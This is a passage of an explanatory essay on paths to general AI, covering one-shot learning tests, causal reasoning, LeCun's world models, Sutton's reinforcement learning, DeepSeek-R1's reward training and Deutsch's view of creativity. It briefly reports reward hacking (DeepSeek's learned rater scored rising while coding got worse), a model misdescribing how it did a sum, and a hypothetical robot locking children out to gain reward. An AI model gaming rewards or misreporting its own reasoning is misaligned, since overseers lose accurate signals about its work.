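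Lake and two colleagues had built a test of this from handwritten characters in 50 alphabets. The solver sees one example of each of 20 characters from a single alphabet and has to match a new drawing to one of them. According to *The Omniglot challenge* (2019), people got 4.5% wrong, though they answered quickly and had no incentive to do well. A simple convolutional network got 13.5% wrong, and the researchers' own system, Bayesian Program Learning (BPL), got 3.3% wrong. BPL represents each character as a short program for drawing it, which specifies the strokes and how they join. It classifies a new drawing by working out which character's program best explains it.

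The networks soon improved. *Local Contrast Learning* (2018) reports a network with 98.92% accuracy on the same test, compared with 96.7% for BPL. Among systems trained without extra, altered copies of the characters, BPL kept the record until the network in *A Relational Model for One-Shot Classification* (2021) beat both BPL and people under that restriction. BPL's early lead also came partly from help that the simple network lacked. Its designers supplied the idea that characters consist of pen strokes, and it learned what strokes are like from recordings of people drawing. So BPL shows that one example can be enough for a learner that already has the right kind of model, but not how a machine could develop one by itself.

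The second test was Frostbite, a 1983 video game in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes. DeepMind's DQN, a network that learned games by reinforcement learning, had matched or beaten people on 29 of 49 Atari games but did badly on this one. After 924 hours of play, its score was less than 10% of that of a professional gamer who had practised for about two hours. Later versions reached 83% and then 96% of the professional's score, but they learned slowly. One of them was below 3.5% after two hours, compared with about 1.5% for random play, and reached 46% after 231 hours. Two of the researchers watched a couple of minutes of expert play and matched the professional within 20 minutes.

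Lake and colleagues were more interested in what a person could do after learning the game. Someone who understands Frostbite can try to get the lowest possible score, or to beat a friend only narrowly to avoid embarrassing them. DQN would have needed extensive retraining for each new goal, because it had learned which moves raise the score but not how the game works.

A reviewer objected that the comparison was unfair, since people come to Frostbite with years of experience of objects, animals and other games, while DQN started from nothing. Lake and colleagues agreed and said this was their point. They wanted to know what form such prior knowledge takes and how much of it is inborn. Astra's quick learning of unfamiliar games suggests that a network can get much of this knowledge from general training. The Frostbite results are therefore good evidence against learning each task from scratch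 but weak evidence against learning from examples.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

We need to know which questions a learner should be able to answer before we can say it has a causal model. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, sorted these questions into three levels. The first, seeing, covers what one observation indicates about another. The second, doing, covers what would happen if someone intervened. The third, imagining, covers what would have happened if things had gone differently.

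Suppose a school offers tutoring before an exam, and most of the struggling students take it while most of the strong ones don't.

| Students | Passed with tutoring | Passed without tutoring |
|---|---|---|
| 100 struggling | 48 of 80 (60%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| 100 strong | 18 of 20 (90%) | 64 of 80 (80%) |
| All 200 | 66 of 100 (66%) | 72 of 100 (72%) |

At the level of seeing, tutoring is a bad sign. If you know only that a student had tutoring, you should think it less likely that the student passed, and a system trained to predict results would be right to do the same. At the level of doing, the answer is the opposite. If the school tutored everyone, 60% of the struggling students and 90% of the strong ones would pass, or 75% overall. If it tutored nobody, the figure would be 60%. (This assumes that nothing besides the students' ability affects both who gets tutoring and who passes.)

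Even a perfect experiment wouldn't settle whether a struggling student who failed without tutoring would have passed with it. It would show only that tutoring raises the pass rate of struggling students from 40% to 60%. If tutoring never harms anyone, it would help 20 of every 60 students who fail without it to pass, so her chance would have been one in three. But tutoring might instead help all 60 pass and confuse the 40 who would otherwise have passed, so that they fail. The experiment would then give the same result, even though she would certainly have passed with tutoring.

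A similar gap separates seeing from doing. Suppose the school's records don't show which students were struggling, so they contain only the bottom row of the table. A second school, where students take tutoring at random and it harms them, could have identical records. No amount of such data or computation would be enough to tell the two schools apart. The causal hierarchy theorem, which Elias Bareinboim and colleagues published in 2022, generalises this. For almost every possible causal system, complete knowledge at the level of seeing leaves some questions about doing unanswered, unless the learner adds assumptions about what causes what. Exceptions exist, but a system picked at random has zero probability of being one.

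A network trained to predict text can learn about causes, because text contains reports of experiments. The sentence "When the school tutored everyone, 75% passed" is evidence about the result of an intervention, even for a reader who has never run a school. Reinforcement learning also lets a model act and observe the results. The theorem is a bigger problem for a learner that has only observational data.

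### Learning from video

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of convolutional networks, wants machines to learn mostly by watching. He was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025 and now chairs a startup, AMI Labs. In 2022 he proposed a machine that learns a world model from observation and uses it to plan. He says language models "can't predict the consequences of their actions" (Tech Times, *Yann LeCun World Models Bet*, 2026), and *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he considers them a dead end.

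Video is full of details that nobody can predict, such as how each leaf on a tree will move. A network that has to predict every pixel spends much of its capacity on them. LeCun's joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) predicts a more abstract representation of the video, which can leave the leaves out. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, describe how Meta trained one:

1. The computer hides parts of a video clip.
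2. A network called the encoder turns the visible parts into long lists of numbers, the representation.
3. A second network, the predictor, uses these to estimate the representation of the hidden parts.
4. A slowly changing copy of the encoder processes the whole clip and so supplies the correct answers.
5. The computer adjusts the encoder and the predictor to bring the estimates closer to those answers.

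If the encoder gave every clip the same numbers, the predictor would always be right and the system would have learned nothing. To prevent this, training sets the copy's parameters to a running average of the encoder's past parameters and never adjusts them to fit the predictions.

V-JEPA 2 was trained on over a million hours of internet video, from which it learned what tends to happen next, but not how a robot's own movements change what happens. Researchers then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of robot arm video, together with a record of the arm's movements. This predictor estimates the next representation from the current one and a proposed action.

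A person gives the system a photograph of the goal. The system tries out 800 possible actions in its model, refines them over ten rounds, and chooses the one whose predicted result is closest to the representation of the photograph. The robot carries out that action, the camera takes a new picture, and the process repeats.

Assran and colleagues compared V-JEPA 2 with two other systems. Octo learned by imitating recorded robot movements. Cosmos also predicts the results of actions, but by generating video. These are the success rates in one of the two laboratories, neither of which appears in the training data, with ten attempts at each task:

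| Task | Octo | Cosmos | V-JEPA 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 10% | 0% | 60% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 10% | 0% | 80% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 10% | 0% | 50% |

Cosmos took four minutes to choose each action, while V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds and considered ten times as many possibilities. Since both systems plan with a world model, this supports LeCun's preference for predicting representations rather than pixels. A 2026 review, *From Generation to Simulation*, cites a later analysis that attributes JEPA's success at physical planning to predicting representations and taking actions into account. The comparison between V-JEPA 2 and Octo is more relevant to model building versus imitation, although those two systems also differ in many other ways.

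V-JEPA 2 had some human help with planning. For the pick-and-place tasks, people gave it photographs of the intermediate stages, such as the hand holding the cup. They also tried several camera positions before finding one that worked. The model's predictions become less accurate the further ahead they extend, which limits how much it could plan by itself.

LeCun's programme includes scaling. Assran and colleagues raised V-JEPA 2's average accuracy on six image and video tests by four points, to 88.2%, with more video, a larger network, longer training and higher resolution. LeCun objects to relying on text and to predicting every detail, but he is happy to use large networks and large datasets.

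AMI Labs has shown little so far. It announced in March 2026 that it had raised $1.03 billion, and Tech Times reported in June that it had about a dozen people and no product. In September, Michael Rabbat, a co-founder of AMI and co-author of the V-JEPA 2 paper, said the company was in a "research and building phase" (ClawBeat, *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets*, 2026). AMI promises to publish openly.

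Most of the public evidence comes from Meta and university groups. In late May, researchers in LeCun's wider circle released two papers, one with a formal proof about what a JEPA can learn and one with a benchmark on which current world models proved brittle. NYU CDS's *The CDS Monthly Research Feature* (2026) describes work by LeCun and three colleagues on a world model that adjusts while planning, for instance when an object weighs less than expected. *LeWAM* (2026) presents a JEPA that learns to predict and to propose actions at the same time. These results are useful, but nobody has yet shown that LeCun's approach outperforms language models at anything language models do well. His claim that language models can't predict the consequences of their actions is also hard to reconcile with Astra's success at planning in unfamiliar games, though planning in those games is very different from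 handling a cup.

### Kepler without Newton

Whether a network can learn the laws behind its data just by getting good at prediction depends partly on what counts as a world model. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people use the term for predictors, video generators, learned simulators and systems that predict actions along with observations. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) chose a demanding definition and a domain where the right answer is known.

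They took the history of astronomy as their model. Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which let him predict their positions very accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also applies to many other things. Under this law, the force between two bodies is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them.

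Vafa and colleagues simulated ten million solar systems using Newton's laws and wrote out the positions of each sun and its planets as a sequence of tokens. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next token. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions.

The researchers then trained the network a little further on a different task, predicting the force on a planet at each moment. A learner that had discovered Newton's law would need very few examples, because the force follows directly from quantities it already uses. They gave the network 1% of the true forces for our own solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly. After training it further on 10,000 solar systems, they used a program to search for the formula that best described its answers. Five separate samples produced five different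 formulas, all of them nonsense. In one, the force depended only on the cosine of the cosine of a mass. When they gave a comparison system the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search found Newton's law every time.

The comparison is unfair in one respect, because the comparison system received the planets' masses directly, while the network could hardly have inferred them from positions. The simulated planets do not pull on one another, so a planet's own mass has almost no effect on its path. But a network that had learned the law of gravity would still have predicted a force that weakens with the square of the distance, and none of the five formulas has that relationship.

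Predicting orbits hardly required the network to learn gravity, because orbits are so regular that knowing their shapes well is enough, as it was for Kepler. Vafa and colleagues found something similar in networks trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The move these networks ranked highest was legal about 90% of the time. When the researchers trained one of them further to reconstruct the board, it often got some pieces wrong. But the incorrect board frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one, so the network had learned enough about the board to predict the next move. Networks that tracked the board more accurately also did better on new questions about it, such as which player had more pieces along the edge.

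Other researchers had earlier read the state of an Othello board from a network's internal activity, which many people took as evidence of a world model. The results are compatible, because a network can encode information without using it when learning a new task.

A learner can discover Newton's law of gravitation if it starts with suitable assumptions. Vafa and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Lemos and colleagues, who built Newton's laws of motion into a different type of network and recovered the law of gravitation from orbital data. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) examines why the transformer failed and argues that its inductive biases, its tendencies to extrapolate in some ways and not others, guide which world model it learns.

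Studies of arithmetic have found a similar patchwork inside language models. In 2024 Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues reported that models do sums with a "bag of heuristics", many small rules that each respond to a simple pattern, such as an answer in a certain range. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic traced how one of its models adds 36 and 59. Some components estimated the size of the answer while others computed its last digit, and together they gave 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the school method of carrying the 1.

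A rough estimate and a correct last digit always give the right answer if the estimate is off by less than 5, so a collection of partial rules can amount to a general method, within limits. The distinction between using such rules and understanding addition is therefore less sharp than it seems. Finding those limits requires tests on unfamiliar cases, such as much longer numbers. These studies cover what a model does in a single step, but a current model can also write out the school method, or write a program, and then follow it.

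### What a capable agent must contain

The orbit network had only one goal, predicting the next position. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that any agent able to achieve many different goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment.

In 1991, before his exchange with Sutton, Brooks argued that the world is its own best model, so an intelligent machine can react to what it senses without representing how the world works. Richens and colleagues challenged this view by asking whether such a "model-free" machine can achieve general ability.

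In their proof, the environment has a finite number of states, and each action leads from one state to another with a fixed probability. A world model is an estimate of all these probabilities. A goal is a series of subgoals to achieve in order, or a choice between two such series. The agent counts as competent if, for every goal with up to n subgoals, its chance of success is at least some fixed fraction of the best possible chance.

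The proof shows how to extract the model from the agent's choices. Suppose that pressing a button opens a door 70% of the time, and that only the agent has ever tried it. We can give the agent the goal of either pulling the green lever and then having the door open more than 50 times in 100 presses, or pulling the red lever and then having it open 50 times or fewer. A competent agent pulls the green lever. We then repeat this with 60, 80 and 90 in place of 50. The agent will switch to the red lever at around 70, from which we can infer the probability that the door opens. With enough goals of this kind, we can recover the probabilities for every action in every state.

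If P is the true probability of a transition and the agent achieves at least a fraction 1 − δ of the best possible success rate, the error in the recovered probability is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

When P = 0.5 and an agent succeeds half as often as the best possible one on goals with up to 101 subgoals, the error is at most 0.1. With up to 10,001 subgoals, it is at most 0.01. Even an agent that often fails must therefore have an accurate model if it can pursue long enough goals. In experiments with 20 states and 5 actions, the method also worked well on agents that failed some goals completely, although the theorem doesn't cover them.

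The guarantee does not hold for goals with only one subgoal. Richens and colleagues prove that nothing useful about the probabilities can be recovered from an agent that optimizes only for the immediate result of its next action, even if it acts perfectly. Such an agent can choose the best action without estimating how likely it is to work.

This helps to reconcile the theorem with the orbit experiment. A system may do well at one narrow task by learning only the regularities useful for that task, but this isn't enough for many long tasks in the same environment, because some goal will eventually depend on each thing the system has left out. This explanation also fits what Lake and colleagues expected of someone who understands Frostbite and can pursue new goals in it.

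The theorem assumes that the agent can see the complete state of its environment and that the rules never change, neither of which is true of ordinary life. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the claim to environments that the agent can see only in part. The theorem also shows only that someone could recover a model from the agent's choices. Richens and colleagues add that the agent need not use the model to plan, and that the result doesn't settle what the agent knows in any deeper sense.

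The recovered model is also closer to Kepler than to Newton, because it lists what each action leads to and need not follow from a short law. In Pearl's terms, it can be used to answer questions about doing, but only about the agent's own actions in the environment as it is. Suppose that pressing a switch always turns on a lamp and a buzzer together. An agent can achieve all its goals without knowing which one sets off the other. But if somebody unscrews the lamp, the agent needs that knowledge to predict whether the buzzer will still sound. Richens and Tom Everitt showed in 2024 that an agent able to adapt to enough such changes must have learned a causal model. Coping with a changed environment therefore takes more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

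Richens and colleagues take their result as encouragement for designs with an explicit world model, such as LeCun's. The result supports such designs only partly, because the proof applies however the agent acquired its skill. If reinforcement learning turns a large language model into an agent that can reach varied, distant goals in some environment, then that agent contains a world model of the environment, though nobody designed one. On this reading, scaling has to produce a world model to succeed, and building one separately is optional. But the theorem doesn't show that scaling will produce such an agent, or how much experience that would take. LeCun could still be right that an agent with an explicit model needs less experience. Encouragingly, V-JEPA 2 needed only 62 hours of robot recordings, but it had first trained on more than a million hours of video.

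## Reinforcement learning and continual experience

Richens and colleagues proved that an agent able to pursue many long-term goals must contain a world model, but their proof doesn't explain how an agent could become so capable. Sutton's answer is reinforcement learning, which he thinks should never stop. He considers language models a "dead end" for superintelligence, according to The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026). This may surprise people who know him from "The Bitter Lesson", since language models look like a success for methods that use more computation.

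Sutton regards language models as both an example of his essay's lesson and a counterexample. They use enormous amounts of computation, but they get their knowledge from text that people wrote, and their parameters stop changing before anyone uses them. He wants an agent that starts with nothing specific to the world and learns from its own experience. What it learned would be very complicated, but he thinks the core architecture could be "something like five pages of code". So Sutton is also looking for a simple core, but he expects to find it in the method of learning rather than in what the agent learns.

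### Is reward enough?

Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough*, made the general case for this core, with Sutton as a co-author. In their setting, an agent repeatedly receives an observation, takes an action and gets a number, the reward, that measures progress towards a goal. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Rewards can represent a wide variety of goals. A squirrel's reward might be less hunger, and a kitchen robot's might be cleanliness.
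2. In a complicated world, it takes many abilities to get a lot of reward. The squirrel has to recognise good nuts, handle them, remember where it hid them and bluff other squirrels that might steal them.
3. An agent that gets a lot of reward must therefore have these abilities, and they must work together.
4. The choice of reward may not matter much. An agent that gets a point for each round pebble might have to learn about tides, invent tools and persuade people to help.
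5. The most general way to get reward is to learn how by trial and error. A powerful enough learner in a rich enough environment should therefore become generally intelligent.

The third step is almost true by definition, because any agent that succeeds must have the abilities success requires. The second is easier to doubt. Silver and colleagues suggest that a kitchen robot would need social intelligence to encourage children to make less mess, but the robot could also lock the children out, which takes little social intelligence. Bacteria also reproduce very successfully with hardly any of the abilities on the list.

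Herbert Roitblat, in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), called the claim so vague that it was almost meaningless, and complained that the paper repeated it instead of offering specific evidence. In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Peter Vamplew and colleagues argued, partly on safety grounds, that agents need separate rewards for separate objectives instead of a single number. Silver and colleagues had noted that one number can combine several objectives, but then somebody has to decide in advance how much each one counts.

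The fifth step matters most for building anything, and Silver and colleagues call it a conjecture. They don't say how to construct the agent, and they don't guarantee how much experience it would need. AIXI also maximises reward, but nobody can run it. So even if the hypothesis is right, it identifies the problem an intelligent agent solves without explaining how to solve it.

### What AlphaZero did without

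The main evidence in the paper comes from Go. Researchers had divided the game into parts such as openings, tactics and endgames, used a different technique for each, and had trouble combining them. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which Silver led, replaced most of these separate techniques with learning. In 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, four games to one.

AlphaGo still relied on human knowledge. It first learned to predict the moves in about 30 million positions from strong players' games, and only then improved by playing against itself. Its designers also gave it some hand-made inputs, such as whether a common tactic would capture a stone. A 2017 successor, AlphaGo Zero, used neither the human games nor these inputs. It began with random play and improved in a loop:

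1. A neural network takes in the board and estimates how promising each move is and who will win.
2. A search uses these estimates to look ahead along the more promising lines, which produces better choices than the network makes alone.
3. The program plays a whole game against itself this way. The reward is +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser.
4. Training adjusts the network to predict the search's choices and the winner. The next search then starts from better estimates.

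After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee. AlphaZero then applied almost the same method to chess, shogi and Go. Silver and colleagues point out that it learned new openings and learned to play safely when ahead, although its only objective was to win.

AlphaZero still had a great deal of help from the rules. Its search used them to determine exactly which moves were legal and what the board would look like after each one. Every game ended with an unambiguous result, and the program could play millions of games, limited only by computation. In 2019, DeepMind's MuZero matched AlphaZero with less of this help, using a model it had learned to look ahead. But MuZero still practised on a real game that enforced the rules and provided the result. A person learning to run a business or raise a child has nothing like this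 to practise on.

### The OaK design

Sutton's "big world hypothesis" holds that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator. The presence of other people is enough to make it so, because their minds are as complicated as the agent's own. An agent therefore can't learn everything before it starts work, and has to keep adjusting its limited knowledge to its current situation. *The World Is Bigger! a Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* extends the idea to agents of any size by treating the agent as part of its environment. Bowling and Elelimy (2025), in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, argue that much of standard reinforcement learning, including its focus on finding an optimal policy, works against continual learning.

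Sutton's proposed design is OaK, short for "options and knowledge". An option is a way of behaving together with a condition for stopping. Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025), from the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute, lists five steps by which the agent builds up abstractions. In his MIT lecture Sutton compared this to a baby exploring its toys, so suppose that the baby has a rattle:

1. The agent constructs a feature from what it senses, such as "the rattle is making a noise".
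2. It sets itself the subtask of making that happen.
3. By trial and error, it learns an option that achieves this, which is to reach, grasp and shake until the noise starts.
4. It learns a model of the option, including how long it takes and what usually follows. For example, a parent may look round.
5. It plans with the model. If it wants attention, it can choose to sound the rattle without considering every movement of its arm.

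The agent can then build new features from old ones and repeat the steps at a higher level. Every part of the system keeps learning, and each weight has its own learning rate, which the agent also adjusts. The last two steps amount to building and using a world model, so Sutton and LeCun agree on more than their slogans suggest. But unlike LeCun's systems, which learn mostly by watching, Sutton's agent learns by acting and chooses its own exercises.

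Nobody has built a large-scale version of OaK. Sutton says it requires reliable continual learning and that "we don't have it yet". It also needs a good way to generate new features. Both problems are difficult, so it's too early to know whether the finished design would fit in five pages.

### Networks that stop learning

Neural networks often forget old tasks as they learn new ones, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Sutton's group at the University of Alberta studied a less familiar problem, loss of plasticity, in which a network gradually becomes unable to learn anything new.

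Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, turned ImageNet into a long series of small tasks. In each task, a network trained on 1,200 pictures from two categories, such as cats and houses, and was tested on 200 new ones before moving on to another pair. The tasks did not get harder, so a fall in accuracy meant the network had become worse at learning. Networks got up to 88% right on the early tasks, but by the 2,000th they did little better than a linear network, which has no hidden units, and some did worse. An earlier version of the study, *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), reports a drop from 89% to 77%.

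A simulated robot with ant-like legs, rewarded for walking forwards efficiently, did even worse. On a floor that never changed, it improved for about 3 million time steps and then got worse, and after 20 million it failed on every attempt. A reinforcement learner's own behaviour changes what it experiences, so it can face shifting data even in a constant environment.

Dohare and colleagues found that many units in the networks had become inactive or nearly identical. A new network starts with small random weights, and long training seems to reduce this initial variety. In *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, Prakash, He and colleagues trace the failure to a collapse in the curvature of the error at the start of a new task, which makes ordinary training ineffective.

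Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, works like ordinary backpropagation but occasionally replaces a unit that contributes very little:

1. It scores each hidden unit by multiplying the size of its output by the total size of its outgoing weights, and averages this over recent steps. With invented numbers, an output of 0.5 and outgoing weights of 0.8 and −1.2 give 0.5 × 2.0 = 1. An output of 0.01 and weights of 0.3 and 0.1 give only 0.004.
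2. It selects the unit with the lowest score, skipping any that are too new to have proved themselves.
3. It gives that unit new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero, so that the fresh unit can't disturb what the network already does.

Continual backpropagation rarely replaces units. In one experiment, it replaced about one unit every 200 updates in a layer of 512. It did better than all the alternatives on the ImageNet tasks. In another test, the researchers added image categories five at a time until there were 100. An ordinary network ended up 5% less accurate than one trained from scratch, but a network using continual backpropagation showed no such loss.

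According to the paper's abstract, only methods that keep adding variety can preserve plasticity indefinitely, but the results are less clear-cut. A standard technique that only pulls weights towards zero allowed a network to keep improving for at least 5,000 ImageNet tasks. On the ant, however, the same technique made the weights so small that the robot couldn't settle on good behaviour. Dohare and colleagues did not test language models because of the cost, but developers already use similar techniques on them. In another experiment, larger networks lost less plasticity than small ones. Loss of plasticity is a real problem, but it's uncertain how badly it would affect the largest networks.

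### Oak Lab

Later in 2026 Sutton left John Carmack's company, Keen Technologies, and founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed. According to The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack*, Sutton called current deep-learning methods "weak and inefficient" and said they need fundamentally new ideas. The lab aims to build an agent with a trillion parameters that learns and plans in real time on 20 watts, about what a human brain uses. The lab also wants to replace large datasets with learning from experience, according to BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*.

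The lab's first research post deals with noise. After an error, ordinary training adjusts all of a network's parameters, even if the error was due to chance. Sutton and Javed's method, NetworkIDBD, learns which signals are predictive and assigns them the credit. In their tests, it found the real pattern while ordinary training fitted the noise. This is a step towards OaK's individual learning rates, but it is still far from the scale of a trillion-parameter network.

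In Sequoia Capital's interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton estimated that language models represent roughly a quarter of intelligence. That figure is an impression, but it shows he thinks they have captured something. He also called catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation. The 2024 experiments don't establish this, because the test with 100 categories kept training the network on the old categories.

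The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents* reports a more specific criticism that Sutton made in June. In his view, generative models imitate people well but can't make real discoveries because they have no way to judge whether what they produce is good. This is a strong objection to a model that has only learned to predict text, but by June leading AI companies had been adding a second, reward-based stage of training for almost two years.

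### Reward for correct answers

OpenAI introduced the first prominent reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 but published little about how it worked. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, described a similar method in detail. The Chinese company DeepSeek started with a network of 671 billion parameters that had learned to predict 14.8 trillion tokens of text. It then trained this network on problems in mathematics, programming and logic whose answers a program can check:

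1. The model writes 16 solutions to the same problem, each with its reasoning.
2. A program compares the final answers with the known one, or runs the model's code on test cases. It gives a reward for a correct result and another for using the required format.
3. The training method scores each solution relative to the other 15, by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the standard deviation.
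4. It makes the text of the above-average solutions more likely and the text of the others less likely.

Suppose all 16 solutions use the right format and four are correct. If we count 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, without grading the reasoning, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct solution then scores (1 − 0.25) / 0.43, or about 1.7, and each wrong one scores about −0.6.

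Reinforcement learning raised the single-attempt accuracy of DeepSeek's R1-Zero on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American competition for high school students, from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model's solutions also became much longer. It increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches, though DeepSeek had given it no examples of how to do so. Its solutions were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek used examples of readable reasoning and further training to make R1, which scored 79.8%. R1 scored 75% on the 2025 competition, so it had not just memorised old problems.

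DeepSeek also tried to copy AlphaZero's search and failed, because there are far more ways to continue a text than a chess game. When it replaced the answer checker with a neural network that rated quality, the ratings in one run kept going up while the model got worse at programming, a problem called reward hacking. Guo and colleagues concluded that scaling up the method remained an open problem for tasks such as writing, which have no reliable check.

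Companies have since put far more resources into this stage. When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, it said it had used about as much computation for reinforcement learning as for prediction. DeepSeek had avoided large-scale reinforcement learning on software engineering because checking the results took too long, but by December 2025 it had trained V3.2 this way on coding, search and other tasks that involve tools.

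### Core or finishing touch?

These results support Sutton on an important point, since reward produced abilities that predicting human text alone had not. Human guidance also sometimes hurt performance. When DeepSeek gave the model a few thousand examples of readable reasoning before the reward stage, the model scored only 59.0% on AIME and needed further training to recover.

But the method depended heavily on what the network could already do. If all 16 solutions are wrong, they all score the same and the model learns nothing about how to solve the problem. A model that solves a problem 15.6% of the time has a 93% chance of at least one success in 16 tries. For a model that succeeds once in 10,000 tries, only about one in 600 groups of 16 contains a correct answer. A network with random parameters would almost never produce one. In DeepSeek's early experiments, smaller models with 7 and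 16 billion parameters did not improve meaningfully on the AIME, although a 7-billion-parameter model already specialised in mathematics did.

R1's additional training also took far less computing time than the original stage of prediction. It used 147,000 GPU hours, or $294,000 at rental prices, while DeepSeek had reported about 2.7 million GPU hours for the original stage. Guo and colleagues think the training text contained a lot of written reasoning, which allowed the network to generate plausible attempts for reinforcement learning to select from.

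In 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues argued that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more reliable at things it could already do. Trained models did better on the first attempt, but the original models solved more problems when given hundreds of attempts at each. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA replied that longer training led to solutions the original model never found, regardless of the number of attempts. Models trained with reinforcement learning have also proved theorems that no one had proved before, so the stronger claim that this training adds nothing new now looks wrong.

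The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Sutton in 2025, suggested a compromise. Few Tokens' *Continual learning* summarises it as the view that imitation is a necessary precursor to true reinforcement learning, much as fossil fuels were to renewable energy. Sutton's supporters could point to Go, where AlphaGo Zero, which didn't imitate people, soon overtook AlphaGo, which did. On this view, today's language models are like AlphaGo, and an equivalent of AlphaGo Zero will eventually replace them.

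One weakness of the analogy is that a beginner at Go gets useful feedback from the start. When a program plays itself, one side wins every game, even if both play at random, whereas a beginner at mathematics who writes random symbols almost never gets anything right. OaK's self-chosen subtasks are meant to fill this gap by giving the agent goals it can achieve long before it can do anything impressive. The idea is sensible, and babies learn a lot before they understand language, but until someone makes it work on a large scale, the evidence favours training with reward on top of learned prediction.

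None of this is the lifelong learning that Sutton considers essential, because reinforcement learning on checkable problems usually ends before a model is released. Current models partly make up for this by keeping notes and earlier reasoning. GPT-6 Astra learned unfamiliar games this way without any change to its parameters. Notes may not be able to hold what a person learns over ten years in a job, because much of that is skill that's hard to write down.

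## New mathematics and the creation of explanations

David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist and pioneer of quantum computing, thinks that the core of intelligence is the ability to create new explanations, and that researchers like Sutton are looking for it in the wrong place. In his essay "Creative Blocks" (abridged version, Oxford Martin School 2012), he wrote that trying to build a machine that turns experience and reward into ideas was like trying to cure infections by balancing the bodily humours. In 2026, AI systems proved a series of famous mathematical conjectures, so we now have much better evidence about his argument than anyone had when he made it.

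### Deutsch's argument

Deutsch's reasoning in the essay goes roughly like this:

1. Human-level AI must be possible. The laws of physics allow a general-purpose computer, given enough time and memory, to simulate any physical object as closely as we like, and a brain is a physical object.
2. People differ from everything else we know of because they create new explanations. They do it by conjecture and criticism, guessing at an answer and then looking for what is wrong with it. Deutsch takes this account from the philosopher Karl Popper.
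3. No procedure can get explanations out of data by extending the patterns in it. Deutsch had seen thousands of calendars on which the year began with "19", but it didn't surprise him when they started to begin with "20".
4. Programmers can't specify this ability in the usual way, by describing the output they want. Anyone who could list the acceptable explanations of dark matter, the unseen material that physicists infer from its gravity, would already have made the discovery.
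5. The ability therefore differs in kind from what other programs do, and improving those programs brings it no closer. The missing piece is a philosophical account of how people create explanations.

Deutsch still holds to the last step of the argument. In *Knowledge Creation and AI*, Siskin summarises one of Deutsch's talks with the line "Progress in AI is not progress in AGI" (artificial general intelligence).

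He nevertheless expected the answer to be short. People have this ability and apes do not, so he reasoned that the information for it must lie in the few differences between human and chimpanzee DNA. He found it plausible that "just a single idea" separates us from the breakthrough. In *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one reader pointed out that if intelligence needs four components and chimpanzees have three, the fourth could be small but useless without the others.

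Other readers in the same discussion objected to the third and fourth steps. They argued that the calendar would mislead only a learner that had seen nothing but a list of years, and that a learner that also knew about counting would expect 2000 to follow 1999. One thought Deutsch should have addressed Solomonoff's ideal predictor, which weighs every possible hypothesis. Another replied that extra data doesn't help when the process behind the data changes. Deutsch could add that knowing how years work is itself an explanation, and that the question is where that explanation came from.

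A program could generate hypotheses about dark matter and test them against astronomers' measurements. "Creativity is just search," one reader wrote. Another replied that this was correct but no more helpful than saying that dark matter is just physics, since nobody knew how to search well enough. That was fair at the time. But the reply to Deutsch's fourth step is stronger than it may look, because a programmer doesn't need a list of right answers if the program can recognise a right answer. Programs can do this best in mathematics.

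### The test he accepted

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed a test to Deutsch in a public conversation on September 24, 2025, according to SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI*. Physicists have been trying for about a century to reconcile quantum mechanics with Einstein's theory of gravity. Altman asked whether Deutsch would be convinced if a future model, GPT-8, worked out a theory of quantum gravity and could tell the story of how it did so, including why it picked that problem. Deutsch agreed that he would.

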